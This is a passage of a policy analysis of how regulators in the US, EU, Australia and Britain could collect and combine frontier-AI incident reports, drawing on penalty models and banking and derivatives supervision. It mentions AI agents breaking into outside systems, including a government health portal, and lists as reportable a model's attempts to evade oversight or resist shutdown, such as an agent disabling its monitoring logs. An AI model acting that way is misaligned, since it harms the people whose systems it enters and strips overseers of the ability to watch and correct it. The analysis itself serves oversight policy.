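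California's law differs from the model in setting a penalty of up to $1 million per violation for a large developer that fails to report an incident or makes a materially false statement about compliance, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). The penalty gives developers a reason to report, but it may be a weak one for A, because $1 million is about an hour and a half of its revenue and a report can harm it in other ways.

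Suppose that news of an incident would bring $5 million in lawsuits, whether A reports it or an official investigation uncovers it. Reporting then costs A $5 million. If A stays silent, detection would cost it $6 million, including a $1 million fine. With a 10% chance of detection, the expected cost of silence is $600,000. Even with an 80% chance, it is $4.8 million, still slightly less than the cost of reporting. With a fine on the EU's scale, $180 million, even a 10% chance of detection raises the expected cost of silence to $18.5 million, so A reports.

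Few companies consider only the financial cost when deciding what to report. Staff may think that reporting is right, and an exposed cover-up can ruin a company's reputation, a loss that no formula captures. Anthropic published several embarrassing incidents in 2026 before any regulator had specified a penalty for hiding them. But these motives may weaken as competition grows or a share sale approaches, so a regulator shouldn't make the reporting system depend on them.

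In Kaplow and Shavell's model, offenders know what they have done, but developers often don't know that an incident has occurred. Most of the delay in the 2026 cases came before the developer had noticed anything. A penalty for hiding known incidents can even discourage a company from looking, since the penalty doesn't apply to incidents it never found. A regulator can counter this by requiring developers to search for incidents, for example by reviewing the logs of every test that had a route to the internet, and by penalising a failure to search separately from a failure to report.

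### People who already know

Employees can raise the chance of detection more cheaply than inspectors can. Suppose 50 people at A know about an unreported incident, and each has an independent 2% chance of telling a regulator. By the same sampling formula, the chance that at least one does so is 64%. Combined with the 10% chance that officials find the incident some other way, this makes the chance of detection about 67%, which raises the expected fine for silence from $100,000 to roughly $670,000.

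Real employees do not decide independently whether to speak up. If A's staff have seen a colleague lose her job for doing so, all 50 may stay quiet. Protecting one employee from retaliation can therefore make her colleagues more willing to speak up too.

California bars frontier developers from retaliating against certain employees who disclose catastrophic risks or violations of the law. According to National Law Review, these employees can sue the company and ask a court to stop the retaliation, while only the Attorney General can enforce the reporting duties. But the protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An accountant at A who notices that the computing bill doesn't match the filings would not qualify, and neither would a contractor's engineer who sees a test go wrong. The state's general whistleblower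 law may protect them if they report a suspected violation, but a near miss that no law requires A to report might not count as a violation.

The EU's general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, and the AI Office runs a channel for anonymous reports.

Corporate fraud cases give some idea of how much insiders help expose wrongdoing. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Employees brought 17% to light, auditors 10% and the Securities and Exchange Commission, the main regulator, 7%. The study covered only frauds that somebody exposed, so it doesn't show how many insiders kept quiet. Still, it suggests that a regulator that relied on audits alone would lose one of its better sources, employees.

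Independent researchers are another source of leads. They discovered some of 2026's runaway-agent incidents before the companies disclosed them, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. Officials still have to verify leads from both researchers and whistleblowers. An employee who reports an incident may have seen only part of it or have a grudge, so the evidence he points to matters more than his opinion of it.

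### Whom the November recommendation covers

In October 2026, the Super Intelligence Force threatened AI developers with unspecified consequences if they did not report incidents. In November it turned to incentives and recommended that federal agencies limit liability for cyber incidents for 12 months. Published accounts disagree about who would benefit.

According to CNA's account of the administration's statement on the force's 12 November meeting, Emil Michael described progress on national standards for AI developers to report safety incidents. The force also discussed ways for providers of critical infrastructure, such as banks and energy companies, to disclose weaknesses and attacks without fear of legal consequences. In this account, the legal reassurance is for these providers, as possible victims of attacks, and not for AI developers.

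Geller also reports, in *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks*, that the task force is encouraging regulators not to take enforcement action against companies when AI overwhelms their defences. The argument is that protections that were reasonable a short time ago may no longer be enough.

The case for including developers comes from a Bloomberg story, which Shorouk News relays in Arabic in *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*. An unnamed official said the force had urged agencies to limit liability for 12 months, possibly longer, because the old grounds for regulatory action might be outdated and might deter companies from sharing information. According to the story, the aim is to get *AI companies* to report serious security incidents.

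These accounts are compatible if the relief covers any company that suffers an attack, including an AI company. If thieves used AI to break into A and steal the weights of A-5, A would be a victim just as a bank would. The safest conclusion is that the recommendation covers victims of AI-enabled attacks. Nobody has shown that it also covers a developer whose own agent attacks somebody else. In the July attack, Hugging Face would qualify under every account. OpenAI would qualify only if "liability for cyber incidents" includes liability for causing them, and that reading depends on a secondhand report of what one anonymous official said.

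The statement of 12 November also did not specify which sectors would have to report or whether reporting would be voluntary, according to Infobae's *El grupo de asesores de IA de Trump busca que bancos* (2026). Nor did it explain how the new protection would relate to the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which was due to expire in December. That law shields companies from some claims under wiretapping and surveillance rules when they monitor their networks and share information about threats. Constantin (2026) warns in *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting* that without the law, company lawyers could block the sharing.

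### Candour against deterrence

A good incident report explains what failed, when the company found out and which safeguards fell short. Hoefer observes that a plaintiff or prosecutor would want to establish exactly these facts. Those who favour relief argue that a company's lawyers will therefore push for short, vague reports, and officials will learn less from each one. Fairness is another argument for giving victims relief, since the threat of a fine can't have encouraged a hospital to prepare for an attack that nobody thought possible a year earlier.

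Opponents worry that companies will take less care if they face no penalty for mistakes. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an American advocacy group, makes a related case in *Now is Not the Time to Limit Cyber Liability and State Enforcement*. It opposes a Senate bill that would limit technology firms' liability and the states' power to act against them, not the force's recommendation, but its point about timing applies to both. AI systems have sharply increased the rate at which people discover security flaws, and if attacks are getting easier, companies need more reason to fix their systems.

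The two sides disagree partly about how much a company should pay for a failure it reports itself, and Kaplow and Shavell's model helps to set that amount. Suppose a security failure carries a $1 million penalty and has a 10% chance of being detected, and the company could have prevented it for $80,000.

| Penalty for a company that reports | Does it pay $80,000 for prevention? | Does it report a failure? |
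|---|---|---|
| $1 million, as for anyone caught | Yes, because silence would cost $100,000 | No |
| $90,000 | Yes | Yes |
| Nothing | No | Yes |

If a regulator fully forgives reported failures, it receives a report on every failure, but more failures occur. The number of reports is therefore a misleading measure of the policy's success, because it rises with the number of failures.

Relief from enforcement can also fail to encourage candour if agencies grant it to every victim, whether or not it reports. Companies then face no penalty for staying silent, but reporting still takes staff time and brings bad publicity, so a company that considers only its own interests has less reason to report than before. Agencies therefore need to make relief conditional on reporting.

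Since the 1990s, the US Environmental Protection Agency has waived the punitive part of a fine for companies that find a violation through their own systematic checks, disclose it within 21 days and correct it, usually within 60. This gives companies a reason to run such checks. The agency can still recover whatever a company gained by breaking the rule, and the policy excludes violations that caused serious harm. An AI version could require a report within 72 hours of detection, preserved logs and a working repair, and could exclude companies that had ignored earlier warnings.

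Another option is to keep the report out of evidence without changing the company's liability for the incident. Congress did this in the 2022 law behind CISA's planned rule on cyberattacks. Courts cannot admit a company's mandatory report as evidence, but plaintiffs can still prove the same facts from the company's ordinary records. A candid report then adds less to the company's legal risk, and the company remains as liable for poor security as before. The protection works less well for incidents that outsiders would never have learned of, since a plaintiff may start asking for records only after learning that a report exists.

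The force's recommendation can achieve only part of this. Federal agencies can decline to bring their own cases, but they can't bind California's Attorney General, the European Commission or a private plaintiff. Even the federal position is unclear to developers. Andrew Ferguson, who helps to lead the force and attended the meeting according to Bloomberg, also chairs the Federal Trade Commission. Shorouk News reports that the commission had begun preparing for legal action against AI companies over product safety. A lawyer at A who read both news stories would probably still advise saying as little as the law allows.

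## What happened when other regulators combined reports from many firms?

Financial regulators have combined companies' reports for decades and have published much of what went wrong. They needed to know how much a banking group owed in total, who was on each side of a derivatives trade, and which technology suppliers banks had in common. A regulator of frontier AI would face similar problems with less to work from.

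### Banks: a group that no supervisor saw whole

Suppose bank P has €100 million of capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. P uses €80 million of it to set up bank S in another country. P's supervisor sees €100 million of capital and S's supervisor sees €80 million, but the owners put in only €100 million in total. P and S then each lend €20 million to the same shipping company. If a bank may lend one borrower up to 25% of its capital, both loans are legal, at 20% of P's capital and 25% of S's. But the group as a whole has lent the company €40 million, which is 40% of the group's capital.

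Consolidated supervision corrects both mistakes. The group prepares its accounts as if it were one company, leaving out its members' stakes in each other and debts to each other, and adding up what each outsider owes the group. One supervisor, normally in the parent's home country, then uses those accounts to judge the group.

The principle is old. The Basel Committee, a group of banking supervisors from the main financial centres, developed it in its Concordat of 1975, according to IMF (1996). But the Concordat took the form of recommended guidelines, which members promised to work towards "according to the means available to them", as the Basle Committee's *Minimum Standards for the Supervision of International Banking Groups* (1992) recalls. (Basle is an older spelling of Basel.)

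The Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI) showed the limits of the guidelines. It had a holding company in Luxembourg and two main banks, one there and one in the Cayman Islands, but its managers ran the group largely from London. Luxembourg's supervisor was therefore responsible for a group that did almost all its business elsewhere. Until 1987 the two banks had different auditors, so neither firm examined the whole group. Supervisors from several countries later began meeting to share information, but each could still directly see only part of the business.

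BCCI failed on 5 July 1991, after its auditor had told the Bank of England about widespread fraud. The British government asked a judge, Lord Justice Bingham, to investigate how the bank had been supervised. The government said that it and the Bank of England had given him all the material he needed (Hansard, 1992). Even so, his report did not appear until 15 months after the collapse.

Better consolidation might have exposed BCCI sooner, but it would not have been enough. BCCI published group accounts, which its managers had falsified by recording fictitious loans and leaving deposits off the books. Consolidating a group's accounts removes double counting but can't reveal unrecorded deposits.

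The Basel Committee responded in July 1992 with four minimum standards:

- a home supervisor that is capable of consolidated supervision must oversee every international bank;
- a bank needs the consent of both its home supervisor and the host country's supervisor before it opens abroad;
- the home supervisor must have the right to collect information from the bank's foreign offices;
- if a bank falls short of any of these standards, the host country can restrict its business or keep it out.

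The last standard gave countries a reason to meet the others, because a bank with a weak home supervisor could lose access to foreign markets. Host countries therefore had to judge the home supervisors of foreign banks. In Hong Kong, *Proposed Criteria for Assessing the Home Supervisor's Capabilities* included whether the law let a home supervisor collect information from the whole group, share it with host countries and stop the group from opening offices in particular places.

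Critics doubted that this would work. *Basle Committee minimum standards* (1992), a law journal article, argued that the standards did not significantly improve regulation and left gaps that banks could use to escape it. *International Banking*, a report by the US Congress's audit office, noted that cooperation between national supervisors was still purely voluntary.

The critics were at least right that the standards would be hard to apply. In October 1996, 21 years after the Concordat, a working group made 29 recommendations for removing obstacles to the supervision of banks' foreign operations (Basle Committee, 1996). The obstacles included secrecy laws that kept home supervisors from seeing records in foreign branches.

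The supervisors had two advantages. Banks already kept accounts in money, under rules that let outsiders check them, and they needed a licence in every country where they wanted to take deposits. A supervisor could refuse a licence to a group whose structure it could not understand. California and New York do not license frontier developers, so their officials cannot threaten to withhold a licence from a company that files vague reports.

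### Derivatives: two reports of one trade

A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate or the price of oil. During the 2008 financial crisis, regulators could not tell who owed what to whom under these contracts. Governments agreed the following year that companies should report their derivatives to central databases. Under the European Market Infrastructure Regulation (EMIR), companies in the EU have reported them since 2014 to privately run databases called trade repositories. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) supervises the repositories, and national authorities supervise the companies.

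The EU normally requires both parties to report each trade by the next working day. This doubles the number of reports, but it lets officials look for omissions without on-site inspections. ESMA's *EMIR and SFTR data quality report 2020* (2021) counted the open contracts that one company had reported with another when the other had reported none with it. There were between 3.2 and 3.7 million on any given date in 2020, or 8–9% of the contracts that could be checked. Some were real omissions. In other cases, one company had reported more than the law required, or two countries had defined a derivative differently.

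The method works only if officials can tell which two reports belong together. Each company has a legal entity identifier, a 20-character code that is the same in every country, and the two parties are supposed to agree on a unique transaction identifier for each trade. A repository pairs two reports when both company codes and the trade code are the same. It then compares the other details, such as price and value, and counts the reports as matched if those are the same too.

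Suppose that bank X and fund Y agree a €10 million interest-rate contract. Several things can go wrong:

| What the repositories receive | Do the reports pair? | Do they match? | What officials see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same codes; X reports a gain of €200,000 and Y a loss of €200,000 | Yes | Yes | One contract with an agreed value |
| Same codes; X reports a gain of €200,000 and Y a loss of €150,000 | Yes | No | One contract with a disputed value |
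| Different trade codes | No | Nobody can tell | Apparently two contracts, worth €20 million |
| A report from X only | No | Nobody can tell | One contract and a possible omission |

A disagreement over value is much less harmful than a failure to pair the reports, because officials still know that the contract exists, who is involved and roughly what it is worth, and they can ask X and Y to explain the difference. If the reports don't pair, the total is wrong and nobody knows there is a disagreement to resolve.

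For years, most of the reports did not pair. FX Markets' *Data reveals Emir swaps report matching rates at 40%* describes the first official figure, which ESMA released only after a freedom of information request. The article calls this a matching rate but doesn't explain which details had to agree. Cappitech, which sells reporting software, cites clearer, later figures from ESMA, which put the pairing rate at 40% in February 2020 and 53% in January 2021. The rate then settled at about 60%, according to a later Cappitech article.

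The share of reports that did not pair fell from around 30% in mid-2024 to roughly 10–12% at the end of 2025, according to the most recent figures, from ESMA's *2025 Report on quality and use of data* (2026).

| Date of the data | Share of reports that paired |
|---|---|
| February 2020 | 40% |
| January 2021 | 53% |
| After Brexit | About 60% |
| Mid-2024 | About 70% |
| End of 2025 | About 88–90% |

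The rise is too large to dismiss, but it can't be measured as precisely as the table suggests. British companies, which had held about half of the open contracts, left the system at the start of 2021. The reporting rules changed in 2024, and ESMA has not always counted the same contracts. It reported about 20 million unpaired derivatives in early 2021, but its summary of the next report gives about 5 million "reconcilable" ones. That term excludes trades with companies outside the European Economic Area, so the two totals may not be comparable.

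Missing reports explain only part of the failure to pair. According to ESMA, 47% of open contracts were unpaired in early 2021, but only 8–9% had a counterparty that had not reported. ESMA's other explanations, listed by Cappitech, include companies identifying the other party wrongly and companies not agreeing how to share trade codes, which are of little use for matching reports if each side makes up its own.

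ESMA attributes the recent improvement mainly to standard formats. Since April 2024, all reports have had to use one computer-readable format from end to end, and many derivatives carry a standard product code. ESMA found that repositories rejected 20% of records at first after the change, though this later fell to between 1% and 2.5%. Companies also had to rewrite 12 million old contracts to fit the new form, and 2% of those were still outstanding in February 2025, after the deadline.

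Following up with companies also helped. National authorities in 18 countries contacted 86 companies about 228 reporting problems. A year later, the number of misreported contracts had fallen by at least half in 149 of those cases. Fines probably contributed less, since those imposed across the EU in 2024 for breaking the reporting rule totaled only €90,000.

Some problems remained in 2025. More than 25% of open contracts had no valuation in the second quarter, and about 10% still had none late in the year. In ESMA's report, the European Central Bank says poor data is still a significant obstacle to using the information fully. When two companies report different numbers of trades with each other, ESMA cannot tell in advance which one is wrong, and if they are in different countries, two authorities have to follow up. The two reports of a trade can also sit in different repositories, which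 then have to compare their records. ESMA described this reconciliation as "challenging" even under the new format, which suggests that separate AI registers in Brussels and New York may not connect easily.

ESMA has published less about matching than about pairing. AsktheEU's *SFTR pairing and matching rates* records a request for both rates for securities loans, a related market with its own reporting law. ESMA pointed to its published pairing figures and said it had no document containing the rest. By 2026 it was tracking mismatches, and its slides on the 2025 data describe disagreements about the loan and the collateral as "consistently high" and falling only slowly. Because of these disagreements, an official could know that two reports concern the same loan but not how much collateral the lender held.

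The cost of this reporting is now under review. The same transaction can fall under several EU reporting laws, and ESMA has asked companies about removing the duplication or letting them "report once". An AI regulator could avoid some of this cost by agreeing on a single form with other regulators before companies build systems for several different ones.

### Technology suppliers: a register built from customers' contracts

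A bank knows which technology companies it pays, and its supervisor can ask for the list. But if 300 banks in 20 countries all depend on one cloud provider, no single bank or national supervisor can see that. Some of the dependence is also indirect. A bank that buys payment software from a small local firm may not think of itself as a customer of the cloud provider that hosts the software.

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires banks, insurers and other financial companies to keep a register of their contracts with technology suppliers. For each contract, the register lists the supplier, the service and the business function it supports. It also lists subcontractors that critical functions depend on and records how hard the supplier would be to replace. National authorities collect the registers and send them to the three European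 Supervisory Authorities, the EU agencies for banking, insurance and markets (ESMA).

The agencies held a voluntary trial for companies in 2024 and analysed nearly 1,000 registers. Only 6.5% passed all 116 data quality checks, according to the accounting firm EY's description of a workshop on the results. Half of the rest failed five or fewer checks. Most registers were incomplete.

On those figures, about 53% of the registers passed every check or failed no more than five. A pass rate counts all errors equally, but how much they mattered depends on which checks failed. A register with a missing contract end date still shows who the supplier is, while one that pairs the supplier's name with the wrong company code could hide a dependence on Amazon or add a supplier that doesn't exist.

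Even so, the trial was informative. The registers listed over 25,000 contracts with roughly 10,000 suppliers, according to EY. By combining them, officials could begin to see which suppliers appeared in more than one register.

The agencies wanted every supplier to be identified by its legal entity identifier, the type of code derivatives traders use. In September 2024, the European Commission insisted that EU suppliers be allowed to use a free code from national company registers instead. The agencies objected that a second code would make the work harder, but the Commission prevailed. A regulator now has to know that two codes can refer to the same supplier, much as an AI regulator would have to know that "a5-feb-b" is A-5.2.

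National authorities delivered the first full set of registers in spring 2025, and the collection is now annual, with a second round in 2026. The 6.5% pass rate comes from the trial and is a poor guide to these later registers, because companies prepared them under a legal duty and after practice.

On 18 November 2025 the agencies designated 19 suppliers as critical to Europe's financial system. The list includes the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, as well as data-centre operators, telecoms companies and software firms. Besides the number of contracts, the agencies had to consider how much damage a supplier's failure would do, how important its customers were, and whether those customers used it for critical functions and could switch to another supplier. A company with 500 contracts for staff training would be less critical than one with 20 contracts for payments.

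The register went beyond the common knowledge that banks use Amazon's cloud by linking named institutions to named suppliers and to the functions that would stop if a supplier failed. Designating a supplier also gave the agencies power to demand information from it and inspect it, so they no longer had to rely on what its customers knew.

The designations came ten months after the law began to apply and nearly three years after it entered into force in January 2023. That was quicker than in the other two systems, probably because supervisors already had authority over every company that had to file. But suppliers aren't required to file matching entries, so there is no second report to expose the omission if a bank leaves a supplier out. The yearly collection can also miss a contract that starts and ends between two reporting dates.

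The register already covers a small part of the AI supply chain. A bank that buys A-5 through cloud B would list B, and perhaps developer A as a subcontractor. But the form has a field only for the type of technology service, not for the model or its version. Operator D's use of A-5 would appear only if a financial company had hired D, and A's in-house use would not appear at all.

### How far the comparison holds

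Finance had records that could be compared before anyone asked companies to share them. The table shows how much of that exists for AI.

| Record | Does a second party know the facts? | Common unit | Common identifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loans between members of a banking group | Yes, but under the same owners | Money | Legal entities |
| Derivatives trade | Yes | One contract, valued in money | Company and trade codes |
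| Technology contract | Yes, but only the customer files | One contract | Company codes, of two kinds |
| Model sold through a cloud provider | Yes, for the sale | Tokens or money, if companies agree | Each company's own names |
| Model used inside its developer | No | None agreed | The developer's own names |
| AI incident | Sometimes | None agreed | None shared across companies |

Two-sided reporting would suit sales of AI models better than AI incidents. Cloud B and developer A have a contract to sell A-5.2, and each has an interest in how much customers use it. B also has a contract with operator D. If each party had to report the deployment under a shared number, missing or mismatched entries would be easy to spot, as they are in a trade repository. The two companies would still have to count usage separately.

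Bank X and fund Y both know about their trade because they agreed to it, but the organisations that AI agents broke into in 2026 had no such agreement to alert them. The two that Anthropic reached about its first three cases hadn't noticed anything, so requiring victims to report incidents would have produced no report from either. In this respect, incidents are more like drug reactions, most of which doctors fail to report, than like derivatives.

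Parties to a derivatives contract also have a reason to check each other's figures, because one party's gain is the other's loss. After an AI incident, by contrast, the developer and the operator may both prefer not to report it. Outsiders affected by the incident have the strongest reason to report it, but they have the least information and often don't know which model was involved.

Differences in units are easier to resolve, because people choose the units. Banks can add euros lent in Luxembourg to euros lent in London, and a supervisor can subtract what one branch owes another. An AI regulator can subtract cloud B's 30 billion tokens from an overlapping total only if A and B count tokens the same way, which it could ensure by defining how to count them. It would also need a rule for counting repeated failures, but no rule would let it add a stolen payroll file to a sabotaged experiment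 and get a meaningful total, as it could with two loans.

An AI regulator would have the advantage of receiving far fewer reports than derivatives regulators do. In 2025 about 184,000 companies reported derivatives to the EU's repositories, which received an average of 53 million new or updated records a day. Officials could not read them all, so a wrong character in a code was enough to make one trade look like two. An AI regulator would receive reports from a few dozen developers and cloud providers at first, and perhaps a few hundred serious incidents a year. Officials could telephone both companies about every doubtful match and correct many errors that a trade repository has to leave uncorrected, although the small numbers would make error rates harder to measure.

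However, an AI regulator would have less time to get its forms right than derivatives regulators had. Derivatives reports took more than a decade to reach a pairing rate of about 90%, and the parties to a ten-year interest-rate contract have time to correct a code or add a valuation while the contract is open. A model such as A-5 may be on sale for only a year or two, under safeguards that change from month to month, so a correction that arrives a year late could describe a model that nobody uses any more.

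## Who should hold the combined view?

No authority oversees a frontier model as a whole, the way a home supervisor oversees an international banking group. A government that wants to fill this gap can choose from three designs: a single regulator that receives every report, a shared intake office that forwards reports to several authorities, or separate authorities that exchange records in a common format.

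### One report, three designs

Suppose three of a country's authorities have an interest in the payroll leak of 3 March. Operator D files its report on 6 March, cloud B on 7 March and developer A on 12 March. The data protection authority needs to know whose bank details got out. The cybersecurity agency wants the fraudster's email and the address that received the data. The AI regulator wants to know which version of A-5 was running and why its safeguard failed.

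If one regulator receives everything, D fills in one form, and by 12 March all three reports are in the same office. If an operator on cloud C reports a similar leak, the same officials will see it. But they also have to judge whether the employers warned their staff in time, which has little to do with AI. And if someone files D's report under the wrong model, no other authority has a copy that would expose the mistake.

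With a shared intake office, D still fills in one form. The office gives the leak a number and sends each authority only the parts it needs, so the AI regulator never receives the employees' names. If D passes the number to B, and B passes it to A, they can include it in their reports too. But a combined view also requires someone to keep an index of all the reports and search it for patterns, and an office set up only to forward reports would have neither the authority nor the staff to do that. And if D ticked "fraud" on the form and left "AI system" blank, the AI regulator might never hear of the leak.

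If the authorities stay separate, D may report only to the data protection authority, because data protection law is the law it knows. The AI regulator gets D's report when the two authorities next exchange records. If they exchange records on the first of each month, the report arrives on 1 April, 26 days after D filed it. Until then, the AI regulator has B's report, which rates the leak as minor, and A's, which may not name D.

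Delay does the most harm when several leaks have one cause. Suppose officials start looking for a common weakness once they have seen three similar reports. A single regulator, or an intake office that searches its index, can start as soon as the third report arrives. If each report is equally likely to go to any of three separate authorities, the chance that one authority receives all three reports is 3 × (1/3)³, or one in nine.

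Separate authorities also create the most paperwork. If 30 companies each report to six authorities, they maintain 180 reporting lines, and the authorities need 15 pairwise agreements to exchange records with one another. An intake office reduces this to 30 lines from companies and six to authorities. Still, keeping authorities separate doesn't require a new agency, and a mistake or political pressure at one of them leaves the others' records intact.

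### Where existing bodies fit

| Body | Incident reports it receives | Answers to | Nearest design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Super Intelligence Force | From developers; the process is still in design | The president and his chief of staff | Shared intake, if the Force builds it |
| CAISSI, the Commerce Department's AI centre | Voluntary reports of control incidents and near misses | Commerce Department | Separate authorities |
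| California's Office of Emergency Services | Critical safety incidents | Governor | Separate authorities |
| New York's DIGIT | The same, from January 2027 | Department of Financial Services | Separate authorities |
| EU AI Office | Serious incidents, from developers | European Commission | Separate authorities, with some forwarding |
| Australia's planned regulator | Not settled | Not settled | Single regulator, for frontier companies only |
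| UK AI Security Institute | None by law | Science and technology department | None |

In the United States, the Super Intelligence Force comes closest to a central point, but its powers are unclear. President Trump gave no indication of its authority when he announced it, according to El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?*. The Force is expected to examine existing ways of reporting incidents and look for improvements that need no new powers, according to STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026), which relays Reuters. It could therefore design a good reporting form but lack the power to require anyone to complete it.

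Washington also has two overlapping reporting channels. Hoefer points out that the Force is looking at AI incidents in general, while October's voluntary federal practices focus on control incidents. A might therefore report the same control incident through both, and officials would need to recognise the duplicate.

Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, wants a single federal department, Commerce, to receive developers' reports of dangerous AI activity. He introduced his AI Incident Reporting Act on 25 June, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). The department would designate the models capable enough to pose significant risks, and their developers would have to report dangerous activity within seven days of discovering it. Reportable events include a model's attempts to evade oversight or resist shutdown,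 theft of its weights, and evidence that it could help to attack critical infrastructure or speed up the development of more powerful AI. The department would tell congressional leaders about the most serious cases within 48 hours and could share reports with intelligence agencies and law enforcement, according to Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*, which carries his announcement. Developers who broke the rules could be fined up to $2 million, InternetUA's *У США хочуть зобов’язати AI-компанії повідомляти про небезпечні збої* (2026) reports.

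Moran's list would cover events that California's law can leave out. If an agent in A's offices disabled the logging that A uses to monitor it, A would have to report an attempt to evade oversight, whether or not A thought the risk of catastrophe had risen. But only developers would report, so Commerce would receive nothing from B and D. A leak of 400 people's bank details also doesn't obviously fit the list, so Commerce might get no report of it from anyone.

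### The European split

In the EU, the AI Office supervises general-purpose models, while national authorities supervise most of the systems that companies build on them. The AI Act partly makes up for this division by requiring national authorities to pass on information about incidents. A national authority that receives a serious-incident report must notify the Commission immediately, and if the incident may have breached fundamental rights, it must also inform the bodies that protect those rights.

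The 2026 Omnibus, the July amendment that postponed the high-risk rules, moved some supervision to the AI Office in Brussels. The Office now has sole charge of AI systems whose maker also developed the underlying model, and of AI systems built into the largest online platforms and search engines. National authorities keep certain areas, including policing, border control, the courts and finance. If A sold its own recruitment tool built on A-5, it would answer to the AI Office for both the tool and the model. A rival's recruitment tool built on A-5 would stay with a national authority. The amendment therefore centralised supervision where one company already held the information about both the model and the system, but left it divided where that information is split between two companies.

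In November 2025 the Commission separately proposed a single entry point for incident reports, run by the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA. A company could use it to meet several reporting duties at once, including those under data protection, cybersecurity and financial law, but the proposal did not include the AI Act's incident reports. The payroll leak could then reach the data protection and cybersecurity authorities through one form, while A sent the AI Office another. Adding AI reports to the entry point would be the simplest step towards a shared intake in Europe.

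### Australia and Britain

Australia changed its approach to AI safety within four months. In July 2026 Andrew Charlton, an assistant minister, said the government would pursue AI safety "through every relevant agency and regulator", according to *Labor signals stronger approach to AI risks* (2026) by Kate Chaney, an independent MP who disputed the plan. In September the government learned that OpenAI's agents had entered the Medicare portal. On 10 November the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced a dedicated AI safety regulator.

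Frontier AI companies operating in Australia would have six duties, which Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) lists:

- maintain security controls throughout development and deployment;
- identify and manage serious risks;
- allow independent evaluation of their models;
- notify the government of incidents rapidly;
- maintain and publish safety and security frameworks;
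- respond to updated standards as the technology changes.

The incidents would include "misaligned behavior" that conflicts with the developer's intentions, according to Boston 25 News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach*. If the law keeps that phrase, it could cover events inside a company's offices that harm nobody. The regulator would impose penalties, and the Australian AI Safety Institute would do the independent assessments.

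All of this is still a plan, and the government published no draft law. Piper Alderman's list of open questions includes which companies the law will cover, what counts as an incident and how soon "rapidly" means. The firm's summary also doesn't name the office that would receive the notices. Even if the new regulator receives them, it would hear from A but not necessarily from B or D, because the announced duties fall on frontier companies.

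Britain has no law requiring frontier developers to report incidents, and the government's AI update of 7 September 2026 listed no bill to create one. A week later, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator. The AI Security Institute, a well-funded technical body, already tests models that developers agree to provide. It could analyse incident reports better than most regulators, but it has no power to demand them.

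### One store of secrets

Hoefer argues for pooling reports because a single strange event looks like an exception, while many reports can show which controls fail repeatedly and which safeguards catch the failures. He also concedes that reports become more sensitive as they become more useful. For example, a file listing every known way past A-5's safeguards would help a thief even more than it would help officials get those safeguards repaired.

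Splitting the file among several authorities makes a breach more likely but limits what each breach exposes. Suppose any government database has a 2% chance of a serious breach each year. A regulator that holds everything then has a 2% chance of losing everything. If six authorities each hold a sixth, the chance of at least one breach is 1 − 0.98⁶, or about 11%, but each breach exposes only a sixth of the file, so the average loss is the same. If the six authorities exchange complete copies, the chance that a thief gets the whole file rises to about 11%, which makes this the riskiest of the three designs.

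The average understates one danger of a single store, because records can reveal more together than apart. An intake office could reduce this danger by keeping a thin index that lists each incident's number, model version and dates, and the authority that holds the full report. Someone who stole the index would learn that A-5.2 had leaked data three times, but not how to make it happen again. Officials could still use the index to match reports, and would request the details only when a pattern justified it. This seems the best compromise between speed and secrecy, provided that the authorities answer such requests within days.

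Trade secrets need the same treatment. American federal officials can face prosecution for disclosing a company's trade secrets without legal authority, which protects A but makes officials cautious about passing on a report. Competition law is a smaller obstacle when companies report to a public body instead of to each other, but the figures that body publishes can still reveal a company's data to its rivals. Suppose only A and one rival sell models on cloud B, and the regulator announces that B's marketplace handles 50 billion tokens a day. A can subtract its own 30 billion and learn its rival's sales. Regulators can avoid this by publishing totals only for groups of several companies.

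A company will also ask who else in government can read its report. The Justice Department announced an AI task force on 5 November. The task force will organise the department's criminal and civil enforcement on AI and be its main contact with the Super Intelligence Force, according to National Law Review (2026). The published memorandum does not say that prosecutors will receive incident reports, but a developer deciding how frankly to write one would notice how closely the two groups are linked.

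Aviation solved a similar problem by having someone other than the regulator receive the reports. American pilots report safety lapses to NASA, which removes their names before the aviation regulator sees the reports. Senator Edward Markey has proposed a comparable five-member board for cyber incidents. It would have no regulatory role, but it could subpoena evidence and would publish its findings. The board would also run a voluntary, anonymised system for reporting near misses, according to ExecutiveGov's *Cybersecurity Bill Seeks Independent Cyber Incident Probe*. Anonymous reports are harder to use in a combined view, because officials cannot link a near miss at company A to the leak that A reported a month later. A neutral office could keep the company's identity in a sealed field and use it only for matching.

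### Reporting once

Companies' main complaint about separate authorities is duplication. From January 2027, company A will have to report the same critical safety incident to both California and New York, with different deadlines. Company A has lawyers to handle this, but a payroll company like D may not. A small firm that is unsure where to report is likely to report only under the duty it knows, or not at all.

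Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte would deal with the duplication through a federal law. Their draft bill would require incident reports and independent safety audits, and would override state laws on model development for three years, according to Semafor's *Washington weighs new bipartisan AI proposal*. Critics say this would stop states from adopting stronger safety rules. The override could also leave a gap in the combined view, because officials would lose their only compulsory American reports if it reached California's and New York's reporting duties before a federal system was running.

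Under California's law, one federal report could already satisfy both governments without repealing anything. The Office of Emergency Services can recognise a federal reporting standard that is at least about as strict as the state's, and a developer can then comply with that standard instead. The voluntary federal practices of October don't replace California's duty by themselves, because the state would first have to recognise a standard as equivalent.

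### Independence, money and staff

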